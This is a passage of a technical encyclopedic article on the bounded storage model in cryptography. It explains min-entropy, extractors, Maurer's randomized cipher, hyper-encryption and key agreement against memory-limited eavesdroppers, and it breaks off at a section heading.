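# The bounded storage model: security against adversaries with unlimited computing power and limited memory

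## What the bounded storage model assumes

The bounded storage model is a cryptographic setting in which an adversary has unlimited computing power but can store only a fixed number of bits about the transmissions she overhears. Honest parties exploit this limit by using a random transmission so long that nobody can record all of it. Ueli Maurer, a cryptographer at ETH Zurich, proposed the model in 1990. Researchers have since used it to design encryption, key agreement between strangers, and protocols for people who distrust each other. Unlike almost all cryptography in everyday use, these schemes have security proofs that do not assume any mathematical problem is hard.

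By convention, the honest parties are called Alice and Bob, and the eavesdropper is called Eve. The long random transmission is a string X of k bits. Eve can store m bits, and Alice and Bob can each store n bits. Usually n is far smaller than m, and m is smaller than k.

### Why perfect secrecy needs a long key

In his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how well a cipher can resist an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. Under his strict definition, a cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the encrypted message (the ciphertext) does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message.

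Shannon proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many keys as there are messages. Under any one key, different messages must produce different ciphertexts, or Bob could not decrypt, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Every message must also be able to produce each of these ciphertexts under some key, because otherwise Eve could rule out a message on seeing the ciphertext. Since one key turns a given message into only one ciphertext, the message needs a different key for each ciphertext, so there are at least as many keys as messages. A 1,000-bit message has 2^1000 possible values, so its key must be at least 1,000 bits long.

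The one-time pad meets this bound exactly. Alice combines each message bit with a fresh random key bit by XOR, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The message 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101. Any four-bit message could have produced this ciphertext. For example, 0000 would need the key 1101, and 1111 would need the key 0010. All keys are equally likely, so Eve learns nothing about the message from seeing 1101. But Alice can use the key only once. If she encrypts a second message with it, Eve can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the key and get the XOR of the two messages. Shannon thought perfect systems were suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where few messages are possible, but saw that the amount of key would be a burden for heavy traffic.

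Letting Alice and Bob talk back and forth does not help. Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, states a more general bound for two parties communicating over an authenticated channel, which Eve can read but cannot alter. Apart from a small correction for imperfect secrecy, their key cannot contain more secret information than their starting data have in common. If they start with a shared key, this gives Shannon's result. If they start with nothing in common, the bound is zero, and key agreement (obtaining a shared secret while an eavesdropper hears everything) is impossible.

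Alice and Bob each make private random choices, and only their public conversation links those choices. With unlimited computing power, an eavesdropper, Eve, can list every set of choices Alice might have made that fits the conversation, pick one according to its probability given that conversation, and compute the key Alice would have computed from it. Alice's and Bob's choices are independent given the conversation, so Eve's key matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does.

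### Limiting computation or limiting storage

Most modern cryptography avoids this by assuming that Eve's computing power is limited. The attack just described would take her an astronomical time, and key agreement schemes from Diffie and Hellman's onwards rely on that. But Maurer points out that nobody has proved any computational problem hard in a reasonable model of computation, so every practical scheme of this type rests on an unproven assumption, such as that factoring large numbers is infeasible. Dodis, Quach and Wichs observe in *Speak Much, Remember Little* that proving such an assumption would imply P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

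Security based on computational assumptions can also weaken over time. Eve can record a ciphertext today and decrypt it when better algorithms or machines arrive, and a large quantum computer would solve factoring and the discrete logarithm problem, on which many public-key systems depend.

The alternative is unconditional security, which holds against unlimited computation and assumes no problem to be hard. Shannon's proof that short keys cannot provide it assumes that Eve ends up with everything sent over the channel. Cachin and Maurer, in *Unconditional Security Against Memory-Bounded Adversaries*, list three realistic ways to prevent this. Alice and Bob can send quantum signals, which an eavesdropper disturbs; rely on noise in the channel; or send more than Eve can store. In the bounded storage model, Eve hears every bit perfectly and is limited only in how much she can store.

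In *Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model*, Dziembowski and Maurer (2004) note that the model, like all cryptography, also assumes that people can generate random keys and that those keys are independent of everything the adversary knows. These assumptions usually go unstated.

### The order of events

The model is easiest to define as a timeline.

1. Alice and Bob may share a short secret key. In some protocols they share nothing.
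2. X goes out. The source may be a satellite, a radio signal from deep space, or Alice herself. Everyone can hear all of it, and Alice and Bob each keep a small part.
3. Eve applies any function she likes to X, using as much time and working memory as she wants, and keeps the result, Z. The only condition is that Z is at most m bits long.
4. X is gone. From here on, Z is all that Eve has from it.
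5. The limit lapses. Eve may acquire unlimited storage, read any further messages between Alice and Bob, and even learn their short key.

A scheme is secure if Eve, after these steps, still has essentially no information about the key or message that Alice and Bob derived from X. Dziembowski and Maurer give Eve the short key in the last step to make the result as strong as possible. They also note that she gains nothing by choosing her function at random, because she could fix the best outcome of any random strategy in advance.

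Step 3 lets Eve store raw bits of X, sums of those bits, or a compressed description of all of X. Maurer's 1990 proof covered only an Eve who stores raw bits, and extending it to arbitrary functions of X took more than a decade.

Much of the interest in the model comes from step 5. In *Everlasting security in the bounded storage model*, Aumann, Ding and Rabin worry that a computation that is infeasible now may become feasible in years or decades, while some old secrets are still highly confidential. Everlasting security addresses this worry. Harnik and Naor explain in *On Everlasting Security in the Hybrid Bounded Storage Model* that once the broadcast is over, the message stays secret even if the private key leaks and the eavesdropper gains more storage. Eve cannot record the broadcast and decrypt it later because she did not have enough memory to store it all when it was sent.

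Eve must not learn the short key until the transmission ends. If she learns it earlier, she knows which parts of X Alice and Bob will use and can store those parts.

### Measuring what Eve does not know

Proofs in this model usually use min-entropy to measure how unpredictable X remains to Eve. Min-entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of the chance of guessing a value correctly in one try. A fair coin has 1 bit of min-entropy, eight fair coins have 8 bits, and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time has −log₂(0.75), or about 0.42 bits.

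Shannon entropy averages over all outcomes, so it can be misleading here. Suppose a key is all zeros with probability one half, and otherwise takes one of 2^100 other values with equal chance. Its Shannon entropy is 51 bits, but its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who guesses all zeros is right half the time.

Statistical distance measures how far a key is from ideal. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome. A coin with 60 per cent heads is at distance ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 from a fair coin. No test can tell apart two distributions at distance ε with an advantage greater than ε, however much computation it uses. So if Alice and Bob's key is within 2^−100 of uniform from Eve's point of view, they can treat it as a perfect one-time pad, except with a probability of at most 2^−100.

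An extractor is a function that takes a partly unpredictable string and a short random seed, and returns a shorter string that is nearly uniform even to someone who knows the seed. For example, suppose Alice and Bob hold three random bits and Eve knows the first. The seed is three more random bits, each 1 in the seed marks a position, and the output is the XOR of the bits at the marked positions. If the seed marks the second or third position, the output is a fair coin to Eve. Two of the eight seeds (000 and 100) mark neither, and then she knows the output, which puts it at distance ½ from a fair coin. The average distance over all seeds is 1/8. With 20 unknown bits instead of two, the average is 2^−21, less than one in two million.

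The formal definition is stricter, because Eve's knowledge need not consist of particular bits. Dodis and colleagues call a function an (α, ε)-extractor if, for every string with min-entropy at least α given what Eve knows, the output is within ε of uniform given both her knowledge and the seed. Such functions exist whenever α is at least the output length plus 2 log₂(1/ε), so a string with 1,000 bits of min-entropy can yield 800 bits that are within 2^−100 of uniform.

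The seed is necessary because, if Alice and Bob always applied the same function to X, Eve could compute that function during the broadcast and store the result. In the simplest schemes, the seed is Alice and Bob's short shared key, which works because Eve does not know the key during the broadcast.

### How much m stored bits can reveal

An extractor is useful only if X keeps enough min-entropy after Eve has stored her m bits. It does, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose X is uniform, so that each of its 2^k values has probability 2^−k. For each stored value z, Eve's best strategy is to guess the most likely X that goes with it. Her overall chance of success is therefore

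Σ_z max_x P(X = x and Z = z).

Every term is at most 2^−k, because no value of X has a greater probability than that. There are at most 2^m terms, one for each value Z can take. The sum is at most 2^(m−k), and its negative logarithm is at least k − m. So storing m bits reduces the min-entropy of X by at most m bits, whatever function Eve used.

In the smallest interesting case, X has k = 2 bits and Eve can store m = 1 bit. If she stores the first bit of X, she has a ½ chance of guessing all of X. She could instead store a bit that is 1 when both bits of X are 1 and 0 otherwise. She then knows X completely a quarter of the time and has three candidates left the rest of the time, so her chance of success is ¼ + ¾ × ⅓, which is again ½.

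That example also shows a weakness of the average, since X has no min-entropy left when Eve's stored bit is 1. Cachin and Maurer therefore prove a bound for individual values. For any r, with probability at least 1 − 2^−r, the value z that Eve holds leaves X with at least k − m − r bits of min-entropy. For the proof, call z rare if its probability is below 2^−(m+r). There are at most 2^m values, so the rare ones together have probability below 2^−r. Learning any other z multiplies the probability of a given value of X by at most 2^(m+r), from at most 2^−k to at most 2^(m+r−k), which gives the claimed min-entropy.

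At realistic sizes, r hardly matters. If k is 2 × 10^15 and m is 10^15 (a thousand terabits), then taking r = 100 leaves X with 10^15 − 100 bits of min-entropy except with probability 2^−100. Dziembowski and Maurer point out that X doesn't have to be perfectly random, as long as its min-entropy comfortably exceeds m. If each bit of X were independently 1 with probability 0.6, X would have about 1.47 × 10^15 bits of min-entropy, and about 0.47 × 10^15 would remain given what Eve stores.

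The result gives Eve's total uncertainty about X, but not which bits she is uncertain about. If she stores the first m bits, she knows those perfectly and the others not at all, so Alice and Bob must use positions she could not predict. Dodis and colleagues prove a companion lemma for that situation. If Eve stores half as many bits as X contains and a random position is announced only afterwards, storing raw bits lets her give the right value there 75 per cent of the time. Storing cleverer functions of the whole string can improve her chances, but only to about 89 per cent at most. Her uncertainty about a single bit is small, but an extractor can concentrate the uncertainty from many bits.

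### Traditional and streaming variants

The name "bounded storage model" covers settings that differ in important ways. Dodis and colleagues distinguish a traditional variant, which has a single random broadcast, from a streaming variant, in which all parties send and process long messages bit by bit in small memory. The traditional variant adds four restrictions, which are stated in terms of long rounds. A long round is a step of a protocol in which someone sends more than m bits, too many for Eve to store.

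| | Traditional variant | Streaming variant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of long rounds | One, at the start | Any number, in either direction |
| Content of a long round | Uniformly random bits | Anything the sender can generate in small memory |
| What Alice and Bob may do with it | Read at most n positions, which they choose in advance | Process every bit, using at most n bits of memory |
| Eve's memory | At most m bits kept after the long round, with no other limit | At most m bits at every moment of the protocol |

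The parity of X, the XOR of all its bits, illustrates the third row. In the streaming variant, Alice can compute it with one bit of memory by flipping that bit whenever a 1 arrives. In the traditional variant, she cannot compute it because she may look at only n positions.

Three of the restrictions limit Alice and Bob, and the fourth strengthens Eve. Security under all four is therefore a stronger result, and it carries over to the streaming variant if Alice sends X as her first message. Dodis and colleagues caution that in protocols where Alice or Bob might cheat, letting one of them choose X is not safe in general, although it was safe in every such protocol published before theirs.

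Impossibility results carry over less easily. Dziembowski and Maurer proved that strangers cannot agree on a key once m exceeds roughly n², but their proof depends on there being only one long round. Dodis and colleagues got past the limit, which for years had seemed to apply to the whole approach, by using many long rounds while keeping the other three restrictions.

### What the limit does not restrict

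The bound on Eve's storage may be many terabytes, and it applies only at one moment, immediately after the transmission ends. She may use unlimited space and time before then to decide what to keep, and afterward to exploit what she kept. In *Information Theoretically Secure Communication in the Limited Storage Space Model*, Aumann and Rabin (1999) warn against confusing this setting with the "bounded space" of complexity theory. That space is usually very small and serves as the machine's workspace, so a bound on it is in effect a bound on computing power.

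The model also puts no limit on Eve's running time, yet even a short key needs no protection from exhaustive search. Against an ordinary cipher, Eve can try every key and keep the one that turns the ciphertext into sensible text. In the bounded storage model, she could learn the right key and still be unable to decrypt, because the key only gives the positions in X where the pad was, and she no longer has X.

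All of this describes the traditional variant. In the streaming variant, the m-bit limit also covers Eve's working memory throughout the protocol, although her computing time is still unlimited. The security proofs of some streaming protocols depend on this stronger condition. Anyone relying on one of these protocols has to bound all the memory Eve can use while it runs, including the fast memory in which she processes data, not only her long-term storage.

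## Turning a short shared key into a long one

The oldest use of the bounded storage model is encryption between two people who already share a short secret. Alice and Bob use X to stretch that secret into a pad as long as their message, then encrypt with the pad in the usual way.

Book ciphers work on a similar principle. Two spies own the same book and agree on a secret page and letter, and the text from that point on is their pad. Dziembowski and Maurer point out that an enemy who also owns the book can try every starting point. After a broadcast, Eve no longer has the full text to search, but she may have kept half of it, and then using a single secret starting point would expose about half of the message.

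### Maurer's randomized cipher

Maurer (1991), in *A Provably-Secure Strongly-Randomized Cipher*, solved this by combining many starting points. He presented the cipher at Eurocrypt in 1990 and published a journal version in 1992.

1. Alice and Bob treat X as a grid of h rows with w bits in each.
2. Their shared key is a list of h random starting positions, one for each row. This takes h × log₂ w bits.
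3. In each row they read ℓ consecutive bits from the starting position, where ℓ is the length of the message. A block that runs off the end of a row continues at its beginning.
4. They XOR the h blocks together to get the pad.

Here is a tiny version with three rows of eight bits, the key (3, 6, 1) and a four-bit message:

| Row | Bits of X | Starting position | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01101001 | 3 | 1010 |
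| 2 | 11010010 | 6 | 0101 |
| 3 | 00111010 | 1 | 0011 |
| Pad (XOR of the blocks) | | | 1100 |

In Maurer's example, X has 50 rows of 10^20 bits. A key of about 3,320 bits encrypts a one-gigabit message, and Alice and Bob read only 50 bits of X for each bit of the message.

To see why the XOR helps, suppose Eve has stored some of the bits of X exactly as they were sent. Each pad bit is the XOR of h bits, one from each row. If she is missing even one of them, the pad bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given what she has stored. If she has stored half of X and there are 40 rows, the probability that she has all 40 bits behind a given pad bit is 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. For a pad of a million bits, the chance that she can compute at least one bit is at most a million times larger, or about one in a million. Twenty more rows would cut that chance by another factor of about a million,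 but would add 20 starting positions to the key.

Maurer proved this in general. If Eve examines a fraction f of the bits of X, then with probability at least 1 − ℓf^h she gets no information about the message. The proof bounds the number of keys that could help her. If the bits she examines are spread evenly, she has fw of them in each row, so she can choose one from every row in (fw)^h ways. Each choice gives her a complete pad bit under exactly ℓ keys, one for each position in the pad. At most ℓ(fw)^h of the w^h keys can therefore help her, which is a fraction ℓf^h. An uneven spread gives her fewer choices, so the bound still holds. In the gigabit example, if Eve examines a quarter of X, her chance of learning anything about the message is less than 10^−21.

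The count has to hold even if Eve chooses each bit to look at based on everything she has seen so far, including the ciphertext. Maurer showed that, whatever she has observed, the keys under which her bits give no complete pad bit all remain equally likely, so adapting her strategy does not improve her chance of getting a complete pad bit. Even if she knew all but one bit of the message in advance, she would still, with the same high probability, learn nothing about the last one.

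The theorem limits how many bits Eve examines, not how many she stores. In the main version of Maurer's cipher, X is a permanent public array that anyone can consult at any time, such as the surface of the moon. Maurer conceded that creating such an array would be about as hard as breaking the cipher, because generating a random bit takes about as much effort as examining one. He therefore suggested broadcasting X, which then needs to be only somewhat longer than Eve's memory. The theorem still applies if Eve stores raw bits of the broadcast. She could instead store the values of Boolean functions of X (functions with a one-bit result), and Maurer conjectured that a similar theorem would hold in that case.

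### Why stored functions need a stronger proof

Suppose Eve can store a third of X, and there are again 40 rows. If she keeps every third bit, she knows a given pad bit with probability 3^−40 and otherwise guesses at random. Alternatively, she could divide each row into groups of three bits and store the majority value of each group, which agrees with any particular bit in the group with probability ¾. To guess a pad bit, she XORs the 40 relevant stored values. Her guess is right when an even number of them are wrong, which happens with probability ½ + 2^−41.

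Her advantage over a coin toss is still minute, but it is about 11 million times larger than if she had stored raw bits. Maurer's argument also fails, because it divides the keys into a few that expose part of the pad and a vast majority that expose nothing. The majority strategy gives Eve a faint hint about the pad under every key, so the most anyone can hope to prove is that she knows almost nothing, not that she probably knows nothing.

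Eve can also learn a pad bit without knowing any of the bits that went into it. Suppose there are two rows of two bits each, a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, and a one-bit message, so there are four possible keys. If Eve stores three raw bits of X, she has the pad under two of these keys. If she stores a₁⊕b₁, a₁⊕b₂ and a₂⊕b₁ instead (⊕ means XOR), she has the pad under all four, because the XOR of her three stored bits is a₂⊕b₂. A general proof has to cover every such strategy, including those nobody has thought of.

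### Cachin and Maurer's proof

Cachin and Maurer published such a proof in 1997 for a different cipher. In that cipher, Alice and Bob use their key to select many positions in X, store the bits there, and later hash them to a shorter pad. The proof has three steps.

After Eve stores her m bits, X still has about k − m bits of min-entropy. If k is well above m, a constant fraction of X is therefore still unknown to her.

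**Random sampling.** Alice and Bob then need to know that their sample contains a reasonable share of that unknown randomness. This is easy to prove for Shannon entropy, because extra information can only lower the average Shannon uncertainty. The last step needs stricter measures of entropy, for which this argument fails. Cachin and Maurer therefore used a lemma that David Zuckerman had proved for running randomized algorithms with imperfect randomness. By that lemma, for all but a small fraction of possible samples, the sampled bits are close to a string with a guaranteed amount of min-entropy.

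The positions also have to come from a short key. Choosing more than a billion of them independently would take about 50 key bits each. Cachin and Maurer choose them so that any two are independent, although three or more need not be. The key consists of two numbers, a and b, and the j-th position is a × j + b, in a finite number system that wraps round. Modulo 7, for example, a = 3 and b = 2 give the positions 5, 1 and 4 for j = 1, 2 and 3. Knowing one position gives no information about any other, except that it is different. The whole list needs only 2 log₂ k bits of key.

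Privacy amplification is the hashing of a partly secret string into a shorter one that is almost completely secret. After the broadcast, Alice picks a function at random from a universal family, in which any two different inputs rarely give the same output. She announces it publicly, and she and Bob both apply it to their stored bits. If the output is d bits shorter than the min-entropy of the sample, Eve can expect to know at most 2^−d/ln 2 bits about it. A difference of about 67 bits brings this down to 10^−20 of a bit. Learning which function Alice chose doesn't help Eve, because the broadcast of X is already over.

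### The satellite example

Cachin and Maurer thought the scheme was on the verge of being practical, and gave an example to support this. A satellite broadcasts random bits at 16 Gbit/s for a day, so the length k of the broadcast string X is about 1.5 × 10^15 bits. Eve can store 100 TB, or 8.8 × 10^14 bits, which leaves about 41 per cent of X unknown to her. Alice and Bob share a key of 102 bits.

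From that key they calculate 1.7 billion positions. Each of them needs about 10 GB to store the positions and the bits found there. Hashing those bits produces about 6 MB of new secret, of which Eve knows less than 10^−20 of a bit, except with a probability of about 10^−4. Storing hundreds of terabytes was a major investment in 1997, but 100 TB would now fit on a handful of hard drives.

The list of positions takes up most of the 10 GB, because each position needs about 50 bits and the value there is a single bit. If Alice and Bob can calculate positions fast enough to work only a minute ahead, they need 7 MB for the current batch and 197 MB for the sampled bits. Their equipment can also be much simpler than Eve's, because they have to stay synchronized with the broadcast and record an occasional bit, while she has to move data at full speed from her receiver to mass storage.

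The scheme's main drawback is the storage it needs for a low failure probability. The number of positions grows with the inverse square of that probability, so lowering it from 10^−4 to 10^−6 means storing 10,000 times as much. The 10 GB becomes 100 TB, which is as much as Eve is assumed to have. Asking for a shorter pad doesn't help, and Cachin and Maurer left open whether a better sampling lemma could. Zuckerman's lemma also understates how much secrecy the sample contains. The proof guarantees only that Eve is missing 3 per cent of the sample, although she is missing 41 per cent of X and would be expected to miss about the same share of the sample.

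Alice must also send the description of the hash function over an authenticated channel after the broadcast. In the example, this description is 197 MB of public data for a 6 MB secret. Cachin and Maurer suggested replacing universal functions with "almost universal" ones, whose descriptions are about five times as long as the output, or about 30 MB here.

Alice and Bob need to share the 102-bit key only once. They can set aside a small part of each day's secret as the next day's key, and use another part to authenticate their messages. However, the failure probabilities add up, so a probability of 10^−4 per day becomes up to 3.65 per cent over a year. Cachin and Maurer also described a version in which Alice and Bob share no key. They choose positions separately and use the ones they both chose.

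### Hyper-encryption

Aumann and Rabin returned to Maurer's approach, in which each pad bit is the XOR of bits at secret positions, and proved it secure against an Eve who stores any function of X. Alice no longer has to announce a hash function, and the number of positions XORed for each pad bit grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the failure probability. Aumann, Ding and Rabin developed the argument further, and Ding and Rabin (2002) called this kind of encryption hyper-encryption.

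This work centers on a proof for a one-bit pad, which holds as long as Eve stores no more than about a fifth of X. Dziembowski and Maurer describe two ways of extending it to a pad of ℓ bits, each with a serious drawback. Alice and Bob can keep the same key and use a fresh broadcast for each pad bit. Eve's storage must then be less than a fifth of a single broadcast, so for a 1,000-bit pad she may hold only 1/5,000 of everything transmitted. Alternatively, they can use a single broadcast, with a separate key for each pad bit. If each pad bit uses 40 positions and k is 10^16, they need about 2,100 bits of key for every bit of the message.

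Ding and Rabin used a key-doubling technique that needs a key no longer than the one for a single pad bit, up to constant factors (Lu 2004, *Encryption against Storage-Bounded Adversaries from On-Line Strong Extractors*). But the broadcast has to be longer than Eve's storage by a factor that grows with the logarithm of ℓ.

This key is 2,100 times as long as the message, while a one-time pad needs a key only as long as the message. The advantage is that Alice and Bob can reuse this key, unlike a one-time pad key.

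### Using the same key again

The secret key in hyper-encryption only selects positions in the broadcast and, unlike the key of a one-time pad, is never combined with the message. Each new broadcast puts new random bits at those positions, so every message gets a new pad.

Eve may learn some of the earlier messages and use the ciphertexts to work out their pads. If those pads revealed anything about the key, she could use that information to store the right parts of the next broadcast. Ding and Rabin proved that the key remains safe against such attacks for an exponential number of uses.

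Lu gives a short proof that applies to any scheme whose pad comes from an extractor with Alice and Bob's key as its seed. The pad and the key together look uniform, so the pad looks random even to someone who has the key, and seeing the pad reveals almost nothing about the key. After the first broadcast, the situation is therefore within ε of one in which Eve has learned nothing about the key. Each later round adds an error of at most ε, so the total error after i rounds is at most iε.

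With ε = 2^−120, Alice and Bob can use one key 2^40 times (about a trillion), and the total error stays below 2^−80. Even if Eve then obtains the key and all the earlier pads, the last pad is still within 2^−40 of uniform to her, except with probability at most 2^−39.

Each of these trillion uses needs its own broadcast, and each broadcast has to be longer than Eve's memory. The definition of security in Vadhan's *Constructing Locally Computable Extractors and Cryptosystems in the Bounded-Storage Model* (2004) also includes two conditions on timing. One is that Alice and Bob must not use a pad until the broadcast it came from is over. If Eve learned the pad while she could still read X, she could test every possible key against it, find the right one, and store exactly the bits she needs.

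The other condition is that each broadcast must stay unpredictable to someone who has seen all the later ones. If a satellite repeated Monday's bits on Friday, and Eve had obtained the key in between, she could decrypt Monday's messages. Perfectly random, independent broadcasts satisfy this condition automatically. Vadhan also allows natural sources with biases and correlations, for which the condition has to be assumed separately.

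### A proof for Maurer's own cipher

By 2002 there were schemes with short keys, schemes with long pads and schemes that needed only a moderately long X, but none had been proved to combine all three with a negligible chance of failure. Dziembowski and Maurer proved that Maurer's 1990 cipher does. Their only change to the design was that a block no longer wraps round at the end of a row.

The proof first reduces the problem to predicting a single bit. If Eve cannot guess any pad bit noticeably better than chance, even when she knows the key and all the earlier pad bits, then the whole pad is close to uniform. The errors for the ℓ individual bits add up.

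Suppose Eve uses a fixed rule to guess one of these pad bits from a fixed stored value z. We call X lucky for z if the rule's success rate on X, averaged over all keys, beats one half by more than a tiny margin. Dziembowski and Maurer proved that, for suitable settings, at most about 2^(−0.09k) of all strings are lucky for a given z. Eve's memory has at most 2^m possible values, so at most about 2^(m−0.09k) of all strings are lucky for any of them. If m is 0.08k, this fraction is about 2^(−0.01k), which is negligible. The argument doesn't depend on how Eve chooses z, so the result holds for every function she might apply to X, even if an oracle told her the best value to store.

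Lucky strings are rare because the rows reduce Eve's advantage one after another. If all the rows but one are held fixed and the starting position slides along the remaining one, each step brings a new random bit into the calculation, and that bit is as likely to make her guess wrong as right. Over w steps, the right and wrong guesses nearly cancel. Averaging over the next row cancels most of the remaining advantage, and so on. In the version of the proof meant for practical sizes, at least half of the rows each cut her advantage in half, so with h rows it falls below 2^(−h/2).

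In their example, Dziembowski and Maurer give Eve a petabit of storage (10^15 bits) and Alice and Bob a key of about 6,000 bits. A source sends 100 gigabits per second for about a day and a half, so k is 1.25 × 10^16, and the grid has 125 rows. Alice and Bob get a 10-gigabit pad that is within 2^−29 of uniform from Eve's point of view. They read one bit in every 10,000 of the broadcast and XOR each block into the pad as it arrives, so besides the key they need memory only for the pad, about 1.25 GB. In the satellite example, Cachin and Maurer's users stored 10 GB to get a 6 MB pad with a far weaker guarantee.

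Eve's storage in this example is 8 per cent of X. Dziembowski and Maurer also proved that the scheme can be secure with the ratio m/k arbitrarily close to 1. This is the best possible, because Eve can break the scheme if she can store all of X. They call the result primarily theoretical because the number of rows becomes very large. With m = k/2, their formula gives about 2,700 rows instead of 125 for the same margin of safety, and the key and the amount of reading grow accordingly. It may be more practical to broadcast twelve times as much as Eve can store.

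### Locally computable extractors

Lu independently achieved short keys by a different method, showing that any extractor gives an encryption scheme with everlasting security and a reusable key. This connected the bounded storage model to a large body of work on extractors, which researchers had been studying for years for other purposes.

Most of those extractors can't be used here because they need all of X as input, and Alice and Bob can read only a small part of it. Vadhan calls an extractor locally computable if, for each seed, its output depends on only a few bits of the input, at positions that the seed determines. He observes that, in retrospect, the cipher of Dziembowski and Maurer and the schemes of Aumann, Ding and Rabin are all locally computable extractors.

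Lu's scheme uses an error-correcting code, which encodes X as a much longer string, the codeword. Each bit of the codeword is the XOR of a few bits of X. The secret key picks one place in the codeword, and the bit there is the pad bit. Alice and Bob need only the few bits of X that determine it, so they never write out the whole codeword. Eve's best guesses for every place form a string as long as the codeword. If she does better than chance, the codeword must be unusually close to her string. Only a limited number of codewords in Lu's code lie that close to any one string, so X would have to be on a fairly short list. That is unlikely because Eve is still too uncertain about X.

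Lu also found a way to choose the positions that uses less key. An expander graph is a network in which every node has only a few links, but a random walk quickly reaches all parts of it. Alice and Bob can treat the positions in X as nodes, take a random walk, and use the positions they pass through. With k = 10^16 and 16 links per node, the first position takes 53 bits of key and each further one takes four. Lu's code needs one more bit per position to decide whether to include it. Forty positions then take about 250 bits of key instead of 2,100, although a walk needs somewhat more steps than independent choices to give the same security. For long pads, he reuses parts of the key in overlapping combinations, so the key length barely grows with the length of the message.

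Vadhan named his method sample-then-extract. Part of the key selects positions in X, and the rest is the seed for an ordinary extractor, which Alice and Bob apply to the bits at those positions. The extractor can read all of its input because the input is now short. Cachin and Maurer's scheme is an early example, which samples pairwise independent positions and uses a universal hash function as the extractor. With a better sampler and a better extractor, Alice doesn't have to announce anything, and the storage no longer grows with the inverse square of the failure probability.

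Vadhan also improved the sampling lemma the method relies on. The surprise of a bit is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, given all the bits before it. If X has min-entropy δk, the surprises in any possible value of X add up to at least δk, an average of δ per bit. A good sampler estimates averages well, so it should pick positions where the average surprise is also close to δ. But such samplers work for quantities with a fixed maximum, and a very unlikely bit can have an enormous surprise. Nisan and Zuckerman, who first proved the lemma, had in effect counted every bit as having a surprise of either 0 or 1, which loses a good deal of entropy. Vadhan caps the surprise at a higher level and proves that the cap almost never lowers the total by much. The sample then has nearly as much min-entropy per bit as X.

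In the satellite example, the improved lemma would guarantee nearly all of the 41 per cent instead of 3 per cent. In principle, Alice and Bob could then extract their 6 MB secret from about 120 million positions instead of 1.7 billion. Vadhan proved that no scheme can do much better, because any locally computable extractor must read about ℓ/δ bits plus an amount proportional to log(1/ε), where δ is the share of X still unknown to Eve.

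The table follows Vadhan's comparison but omits constant factors. It assumes that Eve can store some fixed fraction of X, except where the last column gives a stricter limit.

| Scheme | Length of shared key | Bits of X each user reads | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachin and Maurer | log k | ℓ/ε² | Alice must announce a hash function |
| Aumann and Rabin | log k × log(1/ε) | ℓ × log(1/ε) | Eve stores less than 1/ℓ of X |
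| Aumann, Ding and Rabin | ℓ × log k × log(1/ε) | ℓ × log(1/ε) | Key is longer than the pad |
| Ding and Rabin | log k × log(1/ε) | ℓ × log(1/ε) | Eve stores less than 1/log ℓ of X |
| Dziembowski and Maurer | log k × log(1/ε) | ℓ × log(1/ε) | None |
| Lu | log²(k/ε)/log k | ℓ × log(1/ε) | Pad must be much shorter than X |
| Vadhan | log k + log(1/ε) | ℓ + log(1/ε) | ε must not be astronomically small |

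The cipher with the shortest key is not necessarily the best one. In Vadhan's construction, each pad bit can depend on every bit that Alice and Bob read, so they must store all of those bits before computing the pad. Dziembowski and Maurer argue that a practical system would have to run at the limits of available data rates, where there may be no time for irregular bit selection or heavy processing. In their own scheme, Alice and Bob only have to read blocks and XOR them.

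### Reading errors

All these proofs assume that Alice and Bob read exactly the same bits, which is hard for a receiver picking single bits out of a broadcast at many gigabits per second. XOR makes the problem worse, because one misread bit flips the result. If each pad bit is the XOR of 40 bits of X, Bob will get nearly 4 per cent of his pad bits wrong if he misreads one bit in a thousand, and about 28 per cent if he misreads one in a hundred.

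Vadhan describes a simple way to tolerate errors in reading X when each pad bit depends on only a few bits of X. Alice encodes her message with an ordinary error-correcting code before she encrypts it. Each wrong pad bit produces only one wrong bit after decryption, so the code can correct the errors. This works as long as the error rate in reading X is at most about 1/log(1/ε), so stronger security allows fewer errors.

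*Error Correction in The Bounded Storage Model* replaces the extractor in Vadhan's method with a fuzzy extractor, which lets two people with slightly different readings arrive at the same nearly uniform string. The resulting ciphers tolerate a constant fraction of errors, and their key length and amount of reading are close to what Vadhan's method needs when there are no errors.

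## Agreeing on a key in public with no prior secret

The ciphers of the previous section start from a short key that Alice and Bob already share. If they have never met, they have to agree on that key while Eve listens to everything they say, which is impossible if she can also record it all. Limiting her storage makes it possible, but Alice and Bob then have to store or transmit much more than they would with a shared key.

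### Overlapping samples

Cachin and Maurer were the first to prove that such a protocol works. Chris Mitchell had described a similar system in 1995, but without a security proof. Cachin and Maurer's protocol has five steps.

1. Alice picks q random positions in X. Bob independently picks q positions of his own.
2. While X goes out, each of them stores the bits at their own positions.
3. After the broadcast, they tell each other publicly which positions they chose.
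4. They keep the bits at the positions they both chose and throw away the rest.
5. Alice announces a random hash function, and both apply it to the common bits to get the key.

Eve hears the positions in step 3, but by then X is no longer available. If she stored half of X, she probably knows about half of the common bits, and the hashing removes that partial knowledge. The public channel must be authenticated, because otherwise Eve could pose as Bob and agree on a key with Alice.

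The storage the protocol requires depends on how many positions Alice and Bob need in common. Suppose each stores the bits at q random positions of X, which is k bits long. Each of Alice's positions is also one of Bob's with probability q/k, so on average they share q²/k positions. If X has a million bits and each of them stores 1,000, they can expect one common position. If each stores 10,000, they can expect 100. Each must store at least about √k bits to expect even one position in common.

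To save storage and keep their announcements short, Alice and Bob each generate their list of positions from two numbers, as in the shared-key cipher, so that any two positions on a list are independent. Cachin and Maurer prove that the common positions are also uniform and pairwise independent, because every pair of positions is equally likely to appear on Bob's list. Their earlier proof about Eve's knowledge of a random sample therefore applies to the common positions too.

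### The 1997 example

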